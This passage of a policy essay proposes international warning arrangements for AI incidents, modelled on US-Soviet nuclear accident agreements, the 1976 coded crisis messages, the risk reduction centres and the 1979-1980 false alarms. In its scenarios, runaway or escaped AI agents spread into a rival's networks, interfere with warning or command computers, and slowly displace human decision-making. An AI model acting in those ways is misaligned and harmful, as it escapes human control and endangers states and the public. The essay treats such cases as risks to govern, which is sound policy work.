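Conversations are also only a small part of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear. A ministry that replaces its staff with AI agents may produce no worrying conversations. The parties might do better to measure how often officials overrule an AI recommendation, or how many essential services could run for a week without AI. Such figures are harder to interpret, since officials may overrule a system less often only because it has improved.

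Governments have little incentive to report any of this. They expect AI to enrich their economies, their competitors are adopting it too, and nobody can expose a trend that hasn't been measured. A duty to publish annual statistics would probably work better than a duty to warn, because no minister would have to decide that something had gone wrong. This too has a precedent in health, where WHO has collected countries' figures on antimicrobial resistance, another slow problem, through a separate surveillance system since 2015.

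### Multipolar: when the other side may see an attack

A US working paper of December 1962, written soon after the Cuban missile crisis, warned that one side could mistake the other's accidents or unauthorised acts for deliberate ones. It led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow (Stanley Center, 2020). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about AI in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University. They argue that as systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may find it difficult to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, particularly in cyberspace.

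An accident could plausibly lead to war, but it would not do so automatically. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, judges that even an accidental nuclear detonation would probably not have led to nuclear escalation in most cases. But an AI agent inside a rival's power grid is harder to recognize as an accident than a bomb that explodes on its owner's airfield, because it looks exactly like the first stage of an attack.

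A notice from the agent's owner would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If an attacker would send such a notice 80% of the time and an honest government 90% of the time, the notice barely changes the victim's estimate:

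$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 0.28$$

If the notice includes the means to find and stop every copy of the agent, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to about 5%, assuming an attacker would hand these over 10% of the time and an honest government 80%. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate why a warning between rivals should contain something an attacker would not want to give away.

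Honest governments are reluctant to warn others of a runaway cyber defence agent because the warning shows a rival what the agent can do and reveals that their own networks may be in disorder at that moment. They may prefer to risk a misunderstanding.

The most dangerous AI systems may also be military, and the military nature of the Nyonoksa accident was one of Russia's reasons for giving no notice of it. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun advises China and the United States to build on military principles they already share, such as human control of nuclear weapons, and not to rush into detailed military talks. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to a state, which keeps their channel from becoming a place for accusations. But in the first hours, when a call would be most useful, nobody may know whether an incident belongs in that category. The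 exclusion should apply only after both sides have had a chance to explain. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because an assessor can rarely establish it at the start.

### The agreement of 1971 and its coded messages

The United States and the Soviet Union solved some of these problems in an agreement of 30 September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Each side had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems if they could create such a risk, and announce in advance any missile test that would leave its territory towards the other.

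Five years later, the two governments wrote the messages in advance. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret memorandum from the Carter years, contains a 1976 protocol that covers six situations. Both governments held the full text of the message for each one, so the sender had to transmit only a code word and a number. The table lists the six situations and a possible AI version of each.

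| | 1976 protocol | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may detonate a nuclear weapon | One of our AI systems is out of control and may reach your networks |
| 2 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects | We have found an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 3 | Something is interfering with our warning systems | An AI agent is interfering with our warning or command computers |
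| 4 | An unarmed missile has gone off course and may leave our territory | A test has gone beyond its limits and may touch your networks |
| 5 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and ask you to explain | We have an intrusion that may come from you and ask you to explain |
| 6 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident and we want to explain our own actions | We are disconnecting networks to defend ourselves, not to prepare an attack |

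Three of the six messages are requests for information from the other side, and the protocol obliged the receiver to reply urgently with what it had. A government could use them without knowing whose missile or aircraft was involved. Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations give a victim such a quick way to question a suspected source directly. These requests are probably the most useful part of the protocol for AI, because victims will often notice the damage first.

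The messages were also fast, and the codes would have been faster. According to the memorandum, the Pentagon could send two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, and translating an incoming message took about ten minutes.

It is hard to say how well the arrangement worked. The protocol may have been entirely secret until a presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). There appears to be no public record of either side using the six codes. By the time of the memorandum, presidents had released information about only one set of hotline messages, from the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

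### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres

In September 1987 the two governments added a permanent office on each side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted the centres to manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the governments gave them a narrower role. *Protocol I on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) requires the centres to carry notices of missile launches, allows other messages as goodwill gestures, and keeps all messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The accident messages agreed in 1976 continued to go over the hotline.

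*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. The two sides later exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START arms treaty alone. Operators test the line every two hours. Most messages follow an agreed format and need no senior approval.

Two cases suggest why such habits help. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. The military link to Moscow was down, so the deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Russia that the alert "is not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who watched the radar, and Russia put its strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of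 the closest nuclear calls so far, though some specialists think such accounts exaggerate the danger.

The centres also kept working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia and the United States exchanged about 2,000 New START notices that year. Both sides went on sending launch notices after Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The centres have a better record than the US-China hotlines, probably in part because the centres' operators were in contact every day and had no political decisions to make.

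The record has limits that matter for AI. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that little public evidence connects the centres with the absence of accidental war, and that the centres were no help against deliberate Russian nuclear threats. Governments have also been willing to send each other thousands of missile notices but have sent very few about their networks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov count only 26 cyber notices, the nearest thing to an AI warning, from 2017 to 2022, though the channel carried about 5,000 messages in 2022 alone.

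Nuclear weapons are also easier to cover in an agreement than AI. Governments own every warhead and know roughly how many the other side has, whereas a private company may own the escaped agent. A confidential bilateral line does not warn third countries, so a US-China agreement on the 1971 pattern would work better as an addition to a multilateral treaty than as a replacement for one. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, and these could supply the military part of such an arrangement.

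### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test software simulating such an attack had got into the live display. The North American air defence command launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip twice filled routine messages with false numbers of incoming missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that officers called off the alert each time because satellites and radars showed nothing.

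The Soviet leaders appear to have learned of the November alarm from the American press. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied three weeks later that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". An agreement to notify each other of unidentified objects had been in force for eight years, but it did not clearly apply because there had been no objects. An AI agreement should cover a false alarm that leads a state to change the readiness of its forces or disconnect its networks, because the other side can see the reaction without knowing the cause.

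The false alarms also show that computers should not automatically cut off a country's hospitals or start a counterattack when a warning arrives, because a test message will sooner or later get into the live system. Computers can safely forward a warning to a hundred governments. In 1979 and 1980, people could check the alarms against independent instruments. Recipients of an AI warning will have fewer of these and will depend more on looking for the traces described in the first message.

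### Many incidents at once, and states outside the system

Several powerful AI systems could fail in the same week, especially if their developers used the same faulty software. Each government would then send its own warning about what might be a single problem, and the states receiving them might think that several attackers were acting together. Direct links between states would make this worse. Connecting every pair among $n$ states takes $n(n-1)/2$ links, which is 10 for five states and 190 for twenty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a network of risk reduction centres for the five recognised nuclear powers, a group small enough for direct links to be manageable. A larger group needs a central body to compare the warnings, tell every state when the warnings share a cause, and decide which to deal with first.

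Some states will stay outside any system. More states and private firms are launching rockets, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that this makes it more likely that somebody will mistake a launch for an attack. AI will probably spread more easily than rockets, since anybody can download an open model. Members can still send warnings to outsiders, even though outsiders have no duty to warn them. Under the nuclear convention, a party must warn any state that an accident may affect, whether or not that state has joined. An AI treaty should copy this rule and let outsiders name a contact point without accepting the other duties. This would add little burden for members, and it might persuade an outsider to call them before it retaliated.

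The table gives a judgement on each of the two original models as it stands. In the multipolar scenario, the American-Soviet arrangements would do better than either model.

| Scenario | Nuclear model | Health model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Partly suitable: it covers likely releases and requires a warning "forthwith", but the process may not start if the developer's government has noticed nothing | Partly suitable: listed events need no assessment and victims can start the process, but its time limits are too long for an agent that spreads in hours |
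| Gradual | Unsuitable: no accident or release ever occurs, so the duty never begins | Unsuitable as written, but adaptable: health officials already compare cases with expected levels, while AI has no agreed baseline |
| Multipolar | Poorly suited: weapons accidents are voluntary, and a notice cannot show a rival that an accident was not an attack | Partly suitable: it covers events whatever their cause and an outside body can ask questions, but rivals would have to trust that body with military secrets |
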